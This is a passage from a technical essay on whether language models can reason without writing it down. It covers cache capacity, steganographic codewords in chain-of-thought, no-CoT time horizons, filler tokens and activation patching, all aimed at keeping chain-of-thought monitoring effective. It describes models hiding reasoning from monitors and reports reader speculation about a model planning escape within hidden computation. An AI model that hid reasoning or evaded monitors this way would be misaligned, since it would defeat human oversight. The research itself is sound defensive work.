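where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The capacity is the largest value of I(X;Y) that the sender can reach by choosing how often to use each input.

Millen's example is a machine that stores a single bit, which any of three users can flip. The second user looks at the bit to find out whether the first flipped it an odd or even number of times. If the second user knows what the third did, the machine transmits one bit each time. If the second user doesn't know, and the third is equally likely to have made an odd or even number of flips, it transmits nothing. If the second user doesn't know but the third makes an odd number of flips only one time in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits.

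In all three cases, the first user interferes with the second in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, because a flip can change what the second user sees. Millen proved that noninterference guarantees zero capacity if the users act independently, but this example shows that zero capacity doesn't guarantee noninterference. It also shows that capacity depends on what else the receiver knows, which is the main difficulty with the cache.

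### The raw size of the cache

A transformer stores its keys and values as numbers of fixed precision, so it is easy to count the possible states of its cache. The number of bits that each token adds is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bits per number

The 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. A key-value head is one stored set of keys and values, which several attention heads often share to save memory. Gemma 3-4B has 34 layers with 4 key-value heads each, a head width of 256, and 16-bit numbers:

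2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 16 = 1,114,112 bits

Qasim and colleagues reported a key-value cache of 136 kilobytes per token. A larger model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head width of 128 and 16-bit numbers stores 2,621,440 bits per token. If its vocabulary has 128,000 entries, a written token conveys at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. Each token therefore adds about 154,000 times as many bits to the cache as to the text.

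The raw size is an upper limit, because no code can pass more bits through a store than the store contains. A limit based on a particular code can be too low. Moskowitz and Miller discuss a database in which one user's update takes either four or five milliseconds, depending on whether another user delays it. With only those two durations, the capacity is 223 bits per second. If the second user can also delay the update by two, three or more milliseconds, the limit rises to 465, so an analyst who considered only the simplest code would underestimate the capacity by about half.

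A large store does not necessarily allow long hidden reasoning. The full-bandwidth transformer feeds a single vector from the top layer back to the bottom layer at each token. In a model as wide as Gemma 3-4B, this vector would have 2,560 entries, or 40,960 bits at 16 bits each. That is under 4% of what the same token adds to the cache, but the vector is what lets a hidden chain of reasoning continue from token to token.

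### The text determines the cache

If a standard transformer's cache is deleted, the model can recompute it from the text. The proof is by induction on the layers. Let T be the text, meaning the prompt and every token written so far, and let W be the model's weights.

1. The embedding h₀(i) comes from a table, so token i and W determine it.
2. Suppose that the text up to token i and W determine the outputs of layer l−1 at every token up to i. Layer l computes hₗ(i) from those outputs and nothing else, using fixed operations. The text up to token i and W therefore determine hₗ(i) as well.
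3. By repeating step 2, one reaches the top of the stack.
4. Each key and value is one of these vectors multiplied by a fixed matrix, with keys also rotated by an angle that depends only on position. The text and W therefore determine the whole cache, C.

The proof still holds with latent feedback, as long as the feedback goes through the tokens in order. This is because the state fed into token i comes from token i−1, and the text up to that point determines that state.

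In Shannon's terms, the cache has no uncertainty left once the text and weights are known:

H(C | T, W) = 0

It follows that for any fact Y, such as whether the model intends to cheat,

I(C; Y | T, W) = 0

An observer with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power learns nothing more about Y from the cache. The text also limits how many states the cache can take. A text of n tokens has at most about 17n bits of entropy, and fixed operations can't add any. The larger model's cache therefore carries at most about 17 bits per token, although it has room for 2.6 million.

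Shannon discussed a similar case, a machine that computes the digits of π. The sequence involves no chance, so no channel is needed to send it elsewhere, because a second machine at the destination could compute the same digits. Shannon added that this might be impractical, in which case an engineer could ignore the rule behind the digits and build a channel able to carry any sequence. Likewise, the cache's capacity given the text is zero for someone who can recompute the cache, and its raw size is the limit for someone who ignores where it came from.

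Neither figure applies to a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Such a monitor could in principle recover the information by running the other model on the text, but it normally doesn't run that model, and if it did, it couldn't identify the relevant activations among millions.

### Information relative to a reader's means

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on what an observer can compute. One of its examples is a set of intercepted messages that an opponent has encrypted. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but an analyst who can't break it learns almost nothing from them.

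To define usable information, one first chooses a set V of prediction methods that the observer could apply. V might contain every question a particular monitor could answer about a text, or every linear function of a model's activations. Each method f takes the evidence X and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the average surprise under the best method in V:

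H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y), over all f in V

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the evidence brings:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information. In Shannon's theory, processing data never increases the information it contains about anything else, but processing can increase the information that a limited observer can use. For example, decrypting a message lets someone understand it who could do nothing with the encrypted version. Running a transformer on a text can have the same effect by turning a fact that is implicit in the words into a pattern of activations that a simple method can detect.

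For oversight, the relevant quantity is what the cache adds for a reader who already has the text:

I_V(C→Y | T) = H_V(Y|T) − H_V(Y|T,C)

Suppose a model plans to cheat in half of a set of test runs. A monitor that sees only the text is 60% confident in each of its guesses and is right 60% of the time. If the monitor also has a simple detector trained on the cache, it is 95% confident in each guess and right 95% of the time.

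| Evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 1 bit |
| Text | 0.97 bits |
| Text and cache | 0.29 bits |

The cache adds 0.68 bits of usable information for this monitor, although it adds no Shannon information to the text. A monitor that could work out the same pattern from the text alone would gain nothing from the cache.

Usable information is also easier to measure, according to Xu and colleagues. Shannon information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, such as activations. If the set of methods V is simple enough, an experimenter can train the best predictor in it on a sample, and the error in the estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The predictor may fit accidents of the sample if V is too complex, or miss real patterns if V is too simple.

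A low score is therefore weak evidence about what other readers could find. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about Y but encode it so nonlinearly that a given observer can use very little of it. If a linear detector finds no plan to cheat in the cache, a plan could still be there in a form that linear detectors can't pick up. The measure also applies to one chosen fact at a time, so it doesn't give the total number of usable bits in the cache.

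### The steganographic gap

A model's own later computation may get more useful information from a text than a monitor does. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) define a measure of this difference in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Most detection methods compare a suspicious text with ordinary ones, but nobody has a collection of chains of thought known to contain no hidden messages. Their method instead checks whether the text helps one reader more than another.

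The Receiver is a reader that may know the code. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both do the same task, once with the text Z and once without it, and an experimenter scores their answers. If U is the best average score a reader can reach and X is the task, the Receiver's gain from the text is

I_rec = U_rec(Y|X,Z) − U_rec(Y|X)

The Sentinel's gain, I_sen, has the same form. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains, and dividing it by the Receiver's gain puts it on a scale with a maximum of 1:

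Δ = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

In one experiment, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips. Anwar and colleagues trained it to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel with no training in the codewords gained about 4 points, so the normalised gap was 0.92. A Sentinel that had learned "Sun" and "Moon" but not "East" and "West" gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

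The gap depends on the Sentinel's reasoning effort as well as its training. Making Sentinels reason for longer before answering helped them work out the codewords more often and shrank the gap. More advanced Sentinels did not always do better. On reasoning that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had written in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share patterns that help them decode each other's text, or that stricter safeguards may have limited the newer models.

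The gap also depends on the task. The researchers applied a simple letter cipher to solutions of mathematics problems but left the numbers unchanged. The Sentinel could still use the numbers to predict the answers, so the gap on that task stayed near zero. On a second task, detecting whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more words.

The gap can be zero even when a text doesn't state its content openly. In another test, a model summarised loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The tone helped the model predict decisions that depended on nationality, but an untrained model could use it just as well, so there was no positive gap.

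Anwar and colleagues designed the measure for coded text, but it also suits a standard transformer's latent state, as long as Z is the text and not the cache. A model that has the text can rebuild the cache, so giving it both would add nothing to its score. When the same model reads the text as Receiver, it recomputes the latent state that its earlier tokens produced, and any use it makes of that state contributes to its gain. A gap could then reflect information that only this model's activations make accessible, even if the words contain no code. But it could also mean that the Sentinel is worse at the task, so the two models need similar abilities.

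To use the measure, an experimenter must be able to capture the signal, replay it to both readers and observe what they do without causing real harm. The measure also misses information that affects behaviour only after the test has ended.

### State that the text does not determine

The proof assumes that an observer has the whole text and the weights, and can repeat every operation. If any of these is missing, the cache may contain information in Shannon's sense as well. How much depends on what is missing:

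| What is missing | Most that the state can add to the visible text | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A random starting state | The entropy of the random choice | The numbers, or the seed that generated them |
| Deleted or withheld text | About 17 bits per missing token | The missing text |
| A cache from another agent | About 17 bits per token in the sender's text, if the text determines the sender's state | The sender's text and weights |
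| The exact order of operations | The entropy of the rounding differences | The hardware, software and order of operations |

Different random starts led to similar trajectories in Huginn, so much of the initial randomness may have little effect on later tokens. If a program generates the noise from a 64-bit seed, the noise can add at most 64 bits of information in total, however many tokens the model writes.

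Withheld text can contribute much more. If a company hides a prompt of 1,000 tokens from an outside auditor, the model's state may reflect up to about 17,000 bits that the auditor can't reconstruct. The same is true if a system deletes the start of a conversation to save space but keeps the cache computed from it. An auditor without the weights can't rebuild any of the cache, even with the complete text.

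When a model receives a cache from another agent, the text the sender has read limits how much information the cache can carry, whatever the cache's size. A standard transformer that has read 500 tokens may send a cache of over a billion bits, but that cache can carry at most about 8,500 bits of information from the text. Any withheld text, random starts or caches from other agents included in the sender's state would add to this total.

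Rounding is different because it adds variation to the state without necessarily adding a message. If the order of additions depended on how many other requests the machine was handling, those requests would slightly change the state, much as the third user's flips did in Millen's machine. But that alone would not let the model's earlier computation send information to its later computation.

### How much one vector has held

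A store's raw size sets an upper limit on how much information it can hold. Researchers have also looked for a lower limit by testing how much text a model can recover from a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one vector at the start of a model's input, where a token's embedding would normally go. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the vector until the model predicted a chosen text from it.

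With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book. Part of this success came from the model's knowledge of English, since it can guess many words from the ones before. To separate the two, the researchers measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text:

information gain = uncertainty without the vector − uncertainty with it

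| Text given to Llama-3.1-8B | Longest text recovered | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

With random words, the vectors held half as many tokens but nearly the same number of bits. The limit therefore seems to depend on how much information the vectors must supply beyond what the model can already predict, not on how long or familiar the text is. The amount of text held grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, and sixteen vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens in a model with 1 billion parameters.

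The models used only a small part of the available space. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a vector has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. The information gain on books was 2,120 bits, about 6% of that.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as recovered if the model got more than 99% of tokens right when given the correct text up to each point. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that this test misses failures that occur in ordinary generation, where the model continues from its own output and one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. On texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% by the original test but only about 40% when it continued from its own output.

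Tarasov and colleagues therefore added one token at a time for as long as the model reproduced the whole text without error. Under this stricter test, one vector held 1,438 tokens on average, with an information gain of 4,391 bits. That is about as much information as 258 written tokens can convey, which roughly confirms the size of the earlier result.

The vectors were much less useful for anything except reproducing the text. Placing one before a multiple-choice question lowered the model's accuracy, even when the original text was also in the prompt. When the model had to write out an answer, it lost nearly all of its ability. Blocking the vector's influence in the early layers restored performance. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into producing a particular sequence rather than giving it a compact version of the meaning.

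They also tested models with some of their upper layers removed. Models that kept more layers could recover more text from a vector, and so could wider models. How much a vector can usefully hold therefore depends on the model reading it, as Xu and colleagues' definition would suggest.

These experiments are most relevant to designs with latent feedback, such as the full-bandwidth transformer, which can feed a vector it computed back in as input at the next token. A standard transformer can't do this, because its input at each new token is one of a fixed list of embeddings. The results show that a model can recover thousands of bits from one input vector, but not that a model would learn to write such a vector. An outside program found each one through a long search that used the target text, whereas a model has to produce its state in a single pass.

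### A small message through a slow channel

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can miss a short message that matters a great deal. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a noiseless channel that gets slower each time someone uses it. The first bit takes one tick, the second two, the third four, and each later bit twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

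n / (2ⁿ − 1)

As n grows, this falls to zero, so the channel has zero capacity by Shannon's definition. It still delivers the first four bits without error in 15 ticks. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, although it transmits 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a small message criterion to the usual analysis. The people responsible for a system would decide how much leakage they could tolerate, based on the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and the percentage of it that arrives correctly. They would set stricter limits for more sensitive secrets. Millen later made a similar point about encryption keys, which are short but very valuable. At one bit per second, a 512-bit key leaks in less than nine minutes.

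Hélouët and Roumy define covert channels more narrowly, requiring a capacity above zero. This excludes a leak that can happen only once, because two conspirators couldn't use it to send a message of any length. The requirement makes sense if the concern is a spy copying files. But a language model may need to pass on only a single fact, such as whether it has recognised a test or whether it should put a flaw in the code it is writing.

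Under the small message criterion, the message is one bit long and must arrive before the model acts. If the later computation reads the bit correctly 90% of the time, the channel carries only 0.53 bits by Millen's formula, but the model still acts on the right value just as often. Making the cache smaller would do little to prevent this, because even at a thousandth of its size, the larger model's cache would have room for about 2,600 bits per token.

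## Measuring what models can do without writing it down

Researchers use a model's behaviour to estimate how much hidden reasoning it actually does, since limits on depth and capacity don't show this. They give the model problems, forbid it to write any reasoning, and look for the hardest ones it still solves. If a model can solve a problem this way, an overseer can't count on seeing written reasoning when the same problem comes up inside a harmful task.

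These tests measure all the computation that leads to an answer, and only some of that is state passing between tokens. When a model answers immediately, it has run every token of the prompt through its layers, which researchers often call a single forward pass. If the prompt is "What is 35 × 23 + 133?", the layers at "23" may start on the multiplication, and the layers at the question mark can read what they stored. A correct answer doesn't show how the work was divided between those positions. To find out, an experimenter has to change something about the positions themselves, as filler-token experiments do.

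### Keeping the reasoning out

Tests that forbid written reasoning are informative only on tasks where writing would help. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined the results of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that written reasoning gave large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, models did almost as well answering directly, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Most tests of hidden reasoning therefore use mathematics, puzzles and logic.

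The tester then has to make sure that the model writes no reasoning before its answer. Current models often reason before answering by default, and their developers may not show users the text. Testers turn the reasoning setting down as far as it goes and check the provider's count of reasoning tokens, which outsiders have to trust. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the count was zero for all of the roughly 71,000 answers in one set of runs.

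A model can also work through a problem inside its answer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, prevented this in Anthropic's models by starting the reply with "Answer:", so that the model had to write the number next. The Astra test separates 31 benchmarks with one-token answers from six that need longer ones, such as programs. Each line of a program can be a readable intermediate step toward the next, so a high score on those six is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning.

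Old problems can also distort the measurement, because the model may remember the answers. Greenblatt first tried well-known competition problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of them right without written reasoning. Its success rate was unrelated to difficulty, which suggests memory, since a model solving the problems should have failed more often on the hard ones. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and obscure Hungarian ones. On those, success fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Greenblatt still thinks most of them are somewhere in the training data, but probably not next to their answers.

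Some problems have shortcuts, which are harder to rule out. A model may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so the Astra test adjusts its scores for chance. A model may also predict the result of a long calculation without doing all the steps. This turned out to matter for LatentMathBench, a benchmark of step-by-step calculations.

Unlike these problems, which make a model look better at hidden reasoning than it is, poor prompting makes it look worse. Greenblatt showed each model ten example problems with immediate answers before asking the real question. For Astra, the testers used a new system prompt that told the model to plan nothing and give its answer as the first token, but they had tested earlier models with a different prompt. They doubt that this affects the comparison, but it could account for some of Astra's lead.

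### Time horizons

To put problems of different kinds on one scale, researchers estimate how long each would take a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds half the time. The usual way to find it is to fit a curve, which for the Astra test can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a human takes on a problem, p(t) is the model's success rate corrected for chance, h is the horizon, and s measures how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When s is small, the curve is nearly flat and the horizon is hard to estimate precisely.

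*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) applied this method to easy mathematics problems. It found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and reported that the best models' horizon was doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, based on how long a good high-school competitor would need, and Greenblatt thought these estimates looked roughly reasonable.

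Gould and colleagues (2026) built a broader set of tests for *Think Fast*. As of April 2026, when their data end, the best evidence still pointed to horizons of a few minutes. They estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. Their median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have got there in September 2026. When the group ran it on the same tests, it scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. These are some of the results, in percent:

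| Task, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Such high scores made the horizon hard to calculate, because the tests had too few long problems that Astra might fail. The direct fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the fitted curve was so flat (s = 0.276) that making a problem ten times shorter raised the success rate only from 50% to 65%. The interval for the horizon ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the length of the longest problems in the suite.

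The group therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks where the model's performance didn't vary gave 9 minutes. The group's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

A reader correctly objected that the assumed zeros conflict with the fitted curve. Even after the zeros are added, the new curve predicts about 26% success on two-hour problems, where the group assumed none. The group replied that the original curve was uninformative too, and that it would be surprising if Astra could do the equivalent of 32 hours' work without writing anything. That seems right, but it means the upper end of the estimate rests on judgement. The direct comparison of scores is better evidence. Astra did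 at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

AISI found a similar jump on mathematics. Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that monitoring depends on since May 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, they found that, without writing out any working, Astra could solve problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best model they had tested before could solve problems of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates. The Astra post cites a figure of 30 minutes from AISI, also for mathematics alone, and its own result for competition mathematics is 15 or 24 minutes, depending on how the fit is summarised. If Greenblatt's trend had continued, the best model of September 2026 would have reached 7 or 8 minutes. The problems and the estimates of human time differ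 between studies, so the exact ratio means little, but Astra is well above the earlier models in all three sets of figures.

A horizon of 40 minutes doesn't mean that the model did 40 minutes' worth of hidden steps. A student may spend most of that time looking for the right idea, and a model that recognises the idea at once may need only a short calculation. Grid puzzles often can only be solved by trying a number, following its consequences and going back. A fixed number of layers should make such a long chain of dependent steps difficult, and Astra still did badly on these puzzles. Its horizon was under a minute on KenKen and a few minutes at most on sudoku, although it could do much longer mathematics problems.

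Readers of the Astra post disagreed about how much this matters for oversight. One thought that even four minutes was more than enough for a person to decide to escape and choose harmless-looking first moves, and that a model could repeat this any number of times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if the developer was competent.

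Whether hidden computation can build up over many tokens depends on what carries state between them. A standard transformer can do new hidden computation at every token, but a hundred tokens don't give it a hidden chain of reasoning a hundred times as long, because only the text carries a finished result back to the first layer. The first reader's worry therefore applies fully to decisions that fit within the computation for one token. For plans that need the computation of many tokens, it applies to designs that feed state from later layers back to earlier ones, or to a model that hides its results in coded text.

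### Where the improvement comes from

A large jump in hidden reasoning between two models could come from better training as well as from a new architecture. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle linked stronger hidden reasoning both to better text prediction in the base model and to some architecture changes. It also measured how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains (controllability), which reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase.

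A model can get better at hidden reasoning just by getting better at predicting text, without any new way to carry state. Training rewards it for working out what comes next within the layers it has, because it must predict every next token without pausing to write notes. But the study doesn't rule out an architectural explanation, and a good score alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

In an earlier experiment, OpenAI trained a family of increasingly deep and wide models, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. A small model that reasoned for longer could generally match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI attributes this to the larger model doing more computation for each token, so that more of its thinking can take place in the activations. It calls the extra computation needed to run the small model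 for longer a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend. The experiment also measured what a monitor could detect, so it supports the idea of hidden work only indirectly. Larger models also store more at each position for later positions to read, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that storage from the effect of more computation per token.

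### Filler tokens

A tester can add positions without adding information by putting filler tokens such as "1 2 3 …" between the problem and the answer. If the model's answers improve, the most natural explanation is that it used the extra positions to compute.

A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how this could work. Because the filler tokens come after the problem, the layers at each one can attend to the problem and compute something useful. The model then uses the keys and values from these tokens when it produces the answer. Filler placed before the problem shouldn't help, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

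Filler tokens did not help early models. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit for Claude in 2023, and Sachan's *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Pfau and colleagues pointed out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that these failures could mean either that transformers are unable in principle to use filler tokens or that the ability appears only in larger models.

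Greenblatt has since shown that models did gain the ability to use filler text to answer more accurately. Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on the 907 competition problems when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer. Repeating an ellipsis worked about as well (50%), as did 300 words of lorem ipsum (51%). Claude 3 Opus was the first model with a measurable gain, so the ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

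Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem, which adds positions too but has another advantage. In a single copy, the tokens at the start can't see the end of the problem. In a second copy, every token can see all of the first. These are the results on randomly generated arithmetic, in percent:

| Model | Problem once | With a count to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
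| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

The differences for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are small enough to be chance, and so is GPT-5.2's gain from counting. Gemini 3 Pro got much worse with counting and much better with repeats, so it evidently could use extra positions, but something about the numbers interfered. On the competition problems, Greenblatt estimates that a model able to use repeats gains about 0.4 doublings of its time horizon, a factor of 1.3. This modest gain seems to be about the same for all models above some threshold of ability.

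The Astra testers appended numbers to the prompt in the same way. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with no filler:

| Count up to | Competition mathematics (77.1% without filler) | Hash problems (20.4%) | Strategy problems with numerical answers (92.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 | +1.1 | −14.2 |
| 50 | +6.5 | +2.2 | −12.3 |
| 100 | +9.5 | +3.9 | −10.4 |
| 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
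| 1,000 | +11.6 | +4.5 | −7.5 |

Astra's accuracy on mathematics rose to almost 90% when it counted to 500, which removed more than half of its errors. Scores measured without such filler may therefore understate what a model can do while it writes a long text. Astra did not improve on several other benchmarks because it already answered nearly every question correctly.

The losses on strategy problems suggest that filler does more than add room for computation. It also makes the prompt look odd, and a model's accuracy can change with the wording for no obvious reason. Some of the gains may come from this, perhaps because the model takes the strange format as a sign that the answer matters. Greenblatt tested this by changing the text around the filler. Opus 4.5 scored 50.4% with no explanation of the numbers and 51.1% when the prompt called them distractors, the same as with the original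 wording. These results, the smooth rise in accuracy as filler gets longer, and the similar results from numbers, dots and Latin make extra computation the likelier explanation for the gains in mathematics.

If so, the filler results are the best behavioural evidence that models use state carried between tokens. The filler text contains nothing about the problem, so any help from those positions has to reach the answer through attention. The tests can't show what the model stored there or how much. They also don't show that models carry little state between tokens in ordinary prompts, because the problem's own tokens already provide positions to work at and the gain from filler measures only what extra positions add.

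One of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems illustrates why filler adds width but not depth:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The sign // means division rounded down. One part of the model could work out 77 − −56 = 133 while another does the rest:

−35 × 23 = −805
−805 // 30 = −27
−27 × −68 = 1,836
−65 − 1,836 = −1,901
133 − −1,901 = 2,034

Five of the six operations have to happen in order. The model can use filler positions to do the sixth, and to split up a multiplication, for example by computing 35 × 20 and 35 × 3 at different positions. It can't start the division until the product is ready. Greenblatt didn't select for problems that are easy to divide up, and regards mathematics as more sequential than most intellectual work. But both datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, and the results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic.

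An overseer would notice a model that counted to 500 for no reason. The success of lorem ipsum is more worrying, because it suggests that the choice of words doesn't matter and that ordinary prose might work too. However, all these models read their filler in the prompt. None of the experiments tested whether a model could do hidden work while writing sensible prose of its own.

### LatentMathBench and the question of recurrence

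MBaert pointed out that a looped transformer with shared cache slots could reason without limit between tokens, and later built LatentMathBench, a benchmark that might reveal such a downward path. The benchmark gives a model a long list of small calculations and asks for one number at the end. Its instructions are to work out the intermediate results while reading, and a comment after each line gives the model a place to think about the new value. In principle, a model with a downward path could store each result at one line and use it at the next, however long the list is.

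MBaert suppressed written reasoning with a system prompt and checked that no answer used reasoning tokens. Astra's 50% horizon, counted here in calculation steps instead of minutes, was about four times as long as that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. This was surprising because OpenAI's chief scientist had said that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Anthropic's service blocked the same requests, so there is no comparison with Claude.

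The first version of the benchmark had four variables and used the four basic arithmetic operations, with division rounded down. This allowed several shortcuts. Suppose a = 8 and a line sets d = a + 1. The old value of d no longer matters, and neither does any earlier line that affected only d. If a later line divides d by 8, every value from 8 to 15 gives 1, so a rough estimate of d is enough. MBaert found that on some long tests with a single variable, Astra could predict the result without doing all the steps.

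MBaert therefore made two new versions. One uses only swaps. The other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. None of these operations discards information as division does, so the model can't skip the early lines. All the models did worse on the new versions, but Astra still got about three times as far as any other. MBaert considers the second version, limited to a single variable, the best test of purely sequential calculation.

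Both versions still have shortcuts that need no recurrence. Swaps can be combined in pairs, as with the shuffled cups. The XOR version looks safer, because there is no simple way to merge an addition with an XOR. But a model can calculate one binary digit at a time for all the lines at once. Take this list:

| Line | Value | Last binary digit |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Add 3 | 8 | 0 |
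| XOR with 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Add 1 | 15 | 1 |

For addition, subtraction and XOR, the last binary digit changes whenever the line contains an odd number. Attention can count the odd numbers up to every line in parallel, which gives the last digit at each line without calculating any of the full values. Those digits show where an addition carries a 1 (or a subtraction borrows one), and with the carries known, the same kind of counting gives the second-last digit at every line. Numbers with five binary digits need about five rounds of this, whether the list has ten lines or a thousand. Nobody has shown that Astra uses this method, but because it is possible, success on a long list doesn't prove a long hidden chain.

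A more direct problem is how programs run these models. LatentMathBench puts all the calculations in the prompt, and the reply is a single number. Programs normally process a prompt in parallel, so a looped model with shared slots can't use the downward path there. It could use the path only if the program processed the prompt token by token, or perhaps in chunks. A model could therefore have the recurrence that MBaert described and get no benefit from it on this benchmark.

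Astra's lead can also be explained without a new carrier. For example, Astra may make better use of its layers, as OpenAI's findings on pretraining suggest. MBaert accepts that the result proves nothing by itself, and concludes only that OpenAI's depth figure is a poor guide to how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing. That conclusion seems right. Astra's eventual failure doesn't show that the path is missing either, because a recurrent model would also make mistakes on long lists.

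A better test would have the model itself write a long stretch of filler between the problem and its answer. The tester could then compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when it receives the same problem and filler as finished text. In a standard transformer, the two runs have the same latent state apart from rounding, so the accuracy should be the same. A model with a downward path could answer more accurately after writing the filler than after reading it.

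## Testing whether later tokens use what earlier ones stored

Scores alone can't show whether a result came through the stored state or the text. An experimenter can test this by changing the stored state at chosen tokens and layers, keeping the text the same, and seeing whether the later answer changes. Researchers call this activation patching. When the new state consists of keys and values from another run, the patch is a swap between two caches.

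### A swap between two runs

Suppose a model reads "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 40?" followed by a row of dots, and must then answer immediately. Mozart died at 35, so the right answer is 75. In a second run, the question is about Schubert, who died at 31, so the right answer is 71. The dots are the same in both runs.

The experimenter saves both caches, then replaces the keys and values at the dots in the Mozart run with those from the Schubert run, leaving the state at the question's own tokens unchanged. The model computes its answer from this mixed cache, although the visible text is still a question about Mozart and some dots. If the answer changes from 75 to 71, the state at the dots must have carried something from the Schubert run.

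Other swaps can narrow down what that was. The table gives the expected answer to the Mozart question, depending on what the dots carry:

| Run that supplies the state at the dots | Dots carry the age | Dots carry the finished sum | Dots carry neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart plus 40 (no swap) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Schubert plus 40 | 71 | 71 | 75 |
| Schubert plus 50 | 71 | 81 | 75 |
| Mozart plus 40, worded differently | 75 | 75 | 75 |

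The last row is a control, in which the state comes from a different run with the same age and sum. If the answer still changes, the swap itself is disturbing the model.

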